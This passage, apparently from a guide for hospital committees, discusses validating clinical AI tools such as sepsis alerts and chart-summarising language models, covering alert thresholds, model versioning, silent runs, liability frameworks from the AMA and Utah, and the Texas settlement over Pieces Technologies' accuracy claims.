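In this version of the example, the hospital runs the February weights, but someone has raised the alert threshold from 0.60 to 0.70, so the reported results no longer apply.

The committee should order a re-test, which may take only an afternoon if the vendor kept each test patient's score. Suppose the tool has 68% sensitivity and 95% specificity at 0.70:

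| Hypothetical hospital, one year | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases flagged | 400 | 340 |
| Sepsis cases missed | 100 | 160 |
| False alerts | 950 | 475 |

The higher threshold avoids 475 false alerts but misses 60 more patients. It is the worse choice if a missed case does more than about eight times the harm of a false alert, and most clinicians would probably say it does. The hospital should go back to 0.60 while the committee decides, because there is evidence to support that setting. The committee should also find out why someone raised the threshold. If nurses had begun to ignore the alerts, restoring the old threshold will bring that problem back.

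#### A remote language model with an impressive report

Suppose a vendor offers the hospital an assistant that summarises charts and suggests treatments. A respected independent laboratory has signed and timestamped a report in which the model answers 96% of 5,000 medical exam questions correctly. The assistant sends its requests to the alias "clinical-latest" on a remote service.

This laboratory is more independent than the sepsis vendor, but its report is less useful to the committee because its test conditions differ from the hospital's. The laboratory used its own prompts and exam questions that contained every fact needed for the answer. The hospital would use the vendor's prompts and whichever model the alias pointed to that day, on charts where the crucial fact might be in a three-year-old note. Adding another 5,000 exam questions would not remove these differences.

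The committee should refuse for now and tell the vendor it would reconsider if it had a fixed snapshot, a full manifest, and good results from a test in which clinicians check summaries of real charts. The hospital would then do a silent run. It might accept the tool sooner for a lower-stakes task, such as finding passages in its own administrative policies.

A vendor that uses a fixed snapshot can still bring better models to patients by moving to a newer snapshot once it passes a regression test. If the vendor's supplier offers snapshots, fixing the version takes the vendor little effort, and being unwilling to do it would be a reason for concern.

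### What refusing costs, and what accepting costs

Refusing a good tool can harm patients too. *Clinical Domain*, a chapter in an online book for academic medical centres, describes a sepsis platform that Cleveland Clinic used across more than 760,000 patient encounters. The platform found 46% more sepsis cases than older tools, with a tenth of the false alerts. The chapter attributes these results to careful local validation and continued monitoring, but says hospitals more commonly adopt a tool because of the vendor's accuracy figures, which then do not hold up locally.

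To illustrate the same trade-off, suppose that staff at the hypothetical hospital, without any alert, recognise 70% of sepsis cases in time. Of 500 sepsis patients a year, 150 get treatment late. If the hospital adds an alert with 80% sensitivity, and we assume that staff act on every correct alert and still catch 70% of the patients it misses, 30 patients get treatment late. Refusing the tool would therefore mean 120 more late treatments a year.

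By this estimate, a six-month silent run of a good tool leads to about 60 late treatments that live alerts would have prevented. A hospital with suitable stored records could reduce that number by first measuring sensitivity on old cases, then running the tool silently for a few weeks only to check the data feeds. The estimate probably overstates the tool's benefit, since staff ignore some alerts. In the Michigan test of Epic's first model, about 22% of the flagged sepsis patients had not received antibiotics in time, compared with the 30% assumed here.

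A weak tool has a less obvious cost. If the alert had only the 33% sensitivity found at Michigan, it would miss 335 of the hypothetical hospital's patients:

| Hypothetical hospital, one year | Staff catch 70% of unflagged cases | Staff catch 50% of unflagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| No alert | 150 late | Not applicable |
| Weak alert (33% sensitivity) | About 100 late | About 168 late |
| Good alert (80% sensitivity) | 30 late | 50 late |

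Even the weak alert helps if staff remain as watchful as before, but it becomes worse than no alert once their own catch rate falls below about 55%. It also produces about 1,600 false alerts a year. The good alert misses so few patients that complacency alone could not make it worse than no alert. A committee that doubts a tool's sensitivity therefore has particular reason to protect the usual sepsis checks.

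### A small hospital with no data scientists

A second hypothetical hospital is a tenth of the size, with 1,000 admissions and 50 sepsis cases a year. It has one IT manager and nobody who can analyse a silent run, but it can still ask all five questions. The IT manager can verify a signature with free software, compare the manifests line by line and keep the vendor's notices. The hospital can ask the vendor to arrange validation with a larger hospital that has similar patients and the same configuration.

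A committee could also request what the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* requires from companies that want temporary relief from state rules: a demonstration or test environment, their insurance policy and, for generative products, the test cases they used in trying to make the tool fail. A nurse and a doctor could spend an afternoon entering difficult invented patients into the test environment. They might find a fault that rules the product out, though they would not get an error rate.

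After launch, the small number of cases makes it easier to review them all. A doctor could review the chart of every patient with sepsis, about one a week. This would take about 15 hours a year at 18 minutes per chart, the median time clinicians spent per case in building the Hyperscribe test. An AMA (2026) resolution similarly proposed in April that regular meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, review the outcomes of all patients whose care had involved AI recommendations. For a sepsis alert, the list of patients should come from diagnoses instead of alerts, because a list drawn from alerts would leave out the patients the tool missed.

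If the vendor won't identify the running model or help arrange a test, the small hospital should refuse the alert. It has fewer ways than a large hospital to discover that something is wrong.

### When the evidence turns out to be wrong

Suppose the patient with the wound infection at the hypothetical hospital suffered permanent organ damage because the June model raised no alert. She might sue her doctor, the hospital, the vendor or all of them. US courts have decided few cases like hers. Slides from the State of Utah on AI systems that work with limited supervision list liability and any AI standard of care among matters that "remain unsettled".

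#### The AMA's division of duties

In the autumn of 2026, the AMA set out separate responsibilities for physicians, AI developers and the organisations that deploy the tools. Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, reports the AMA's argument that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against AI harming patients when they have little control over how others develop and deploy it. Bruce (2026), in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*, reports that the framework also targets indemnification clauses in vendor contracts, which settle who pays if one party's product leads to a claim against the other.

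In November, the AMA called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible if an organisation requires the use of a product that then causes harm.

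The AMA represents doctors, so it has an interest in moving liability elsewhere, but its argument about control is strong when a vendor silently updates a model, because no doctor at the bedside can tell that the weights have changed. The argument is weaker when a treatment suggestion contradicts the chart in front of the doctor, and a broad legal shield could reduce doctors' incentive to check. Bettelheim notes that hospitals likewise generally favour making developers and vendors responsible for monitoring performance, while the device makers' trade group opposes monitoring rules that add burdens regardless of a product's risk.

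#### Contracts and disclaimers

A vendor's licence may state that clinicians make all final decisions. Bettelheim describes an Alabama wrongful-death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which such a term protected the software developer from liability. The term can therefore affect who has to compensate a patient's family, even if the patient never saw it.

That clause fits a missed alert poorly, because a doctor can overrule a recommendation but makes no decision about an alert that never appears. Before the hospital signs, its lawyers should ask for an exception that makes the vendor responsible for undisclosed changes and for false statements about the tested version. They should also check that the vendor's insurance would cover a serious claim, because a start-up may not have the money to pay one itself.

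Signed evidence could help in such a dispute, because a timestamped statement listing hashes makes it much harder for a vendor to deny which model it claimed to have tested. The hospital's records can also be used against it if they show that the committee knew about a mismatch and did nothing.

#### The hospital's own duty

Buying a tested product does not relieve a hospital of its duties to patients. In *Thompson v. Nason Hospital* (1991), Pennsylvania's highest court held that hospitals must use reasonable care to maintain safe and adequate equipment and must adopt and enforce adequate policies for patient care. Not every state follows the same rule, and the case did not involve AI. But a patient's lawyer could plausibly argue that these duties include checking which version of a sepsis alert is running.

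Utah's draft would make part of this explicit. For each AI tool, a hospital would have to record its version, its class of autonomy, the patients it covers, who may act on its output, when a clinician must review that output, who is told about failures, and who is legally responsible for the tool. The state would enforce these duties through the hospital's licence. A clinician who relied on a wrong output would be presumed to have met the standard of care, unless something in the system could reasonably have revealed the error. Nonalgorithmic stresses that this presumption would not protect the developer or the hospital, for example if the hospital chose unsafe settings or failed to monitor the tool.

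The draft is stricter about AI that takes a clinical action before anyone checks its output. It would treat each party that controls such a tool as a healthcare provider, and the patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. A hospital that sets the thresholds might count as a controller. The draft is for the 2027 legislative session and could change a great deal before then.

Juries may also consider how accurate a tool is. In a Brown University experiment, 652 adults read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed. With no AI in the story, 56.3% sided with the patient. The share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms. Participants only read a summary, so real trials could turn out differently. Still, the results suggest that a hospital should record its alert's positive predictive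 value, since about 70% of the alerts at the hypothetical hospital are false.

The hospital's own record of how staff use a tool may be just as valuable. Nonalgorithmic recommends logging overridden alerts, reversed outputs and the time each review took, citing a Medicare pilot of AI-assisted approvals. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised the figure to 84%. Without those records, nobody could have known how much the reviewers were correcting the AI.

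#### The Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies

Regulators can act on accuracy claims even when no patient has sued. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold a generative AI tool that summarised patients' conditions and treatment, and at least four large Texas hospitals gave it live patient data. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with the company after an investigation found that its figures were probably inaccurate and might have misled hospitals.

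Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine. It agreed that for five years it would either explain how it defined and calculated such figures in its marketing or have an independent auditor substantiate them. It also had to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

By the rule of three, supporting the advertised rate of below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independently checked summaries with no severe errors. Before buying, a committee could have asked how many summaries the company had checked, who checked them, and what it counted as severe. A cryptographic signature on the claim would not have provided that information.

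The settlement concerned what a company told its customers. If the hypothetical vendor kept presenting its February report as evidence for "sepsis-current" after 18 June, a state might take a similar interest. The hypothetical hospital's position would depend partly on when the patient was injured. If she was injured before the hash check failed, the hospital could argue that the vendor had misled it, although her lawyer would ask why it had accepted an alias. That argument would be much harder to make if she was injured after the check failed and the hospital had left the June model running without a re-test or extra sepsis checks.
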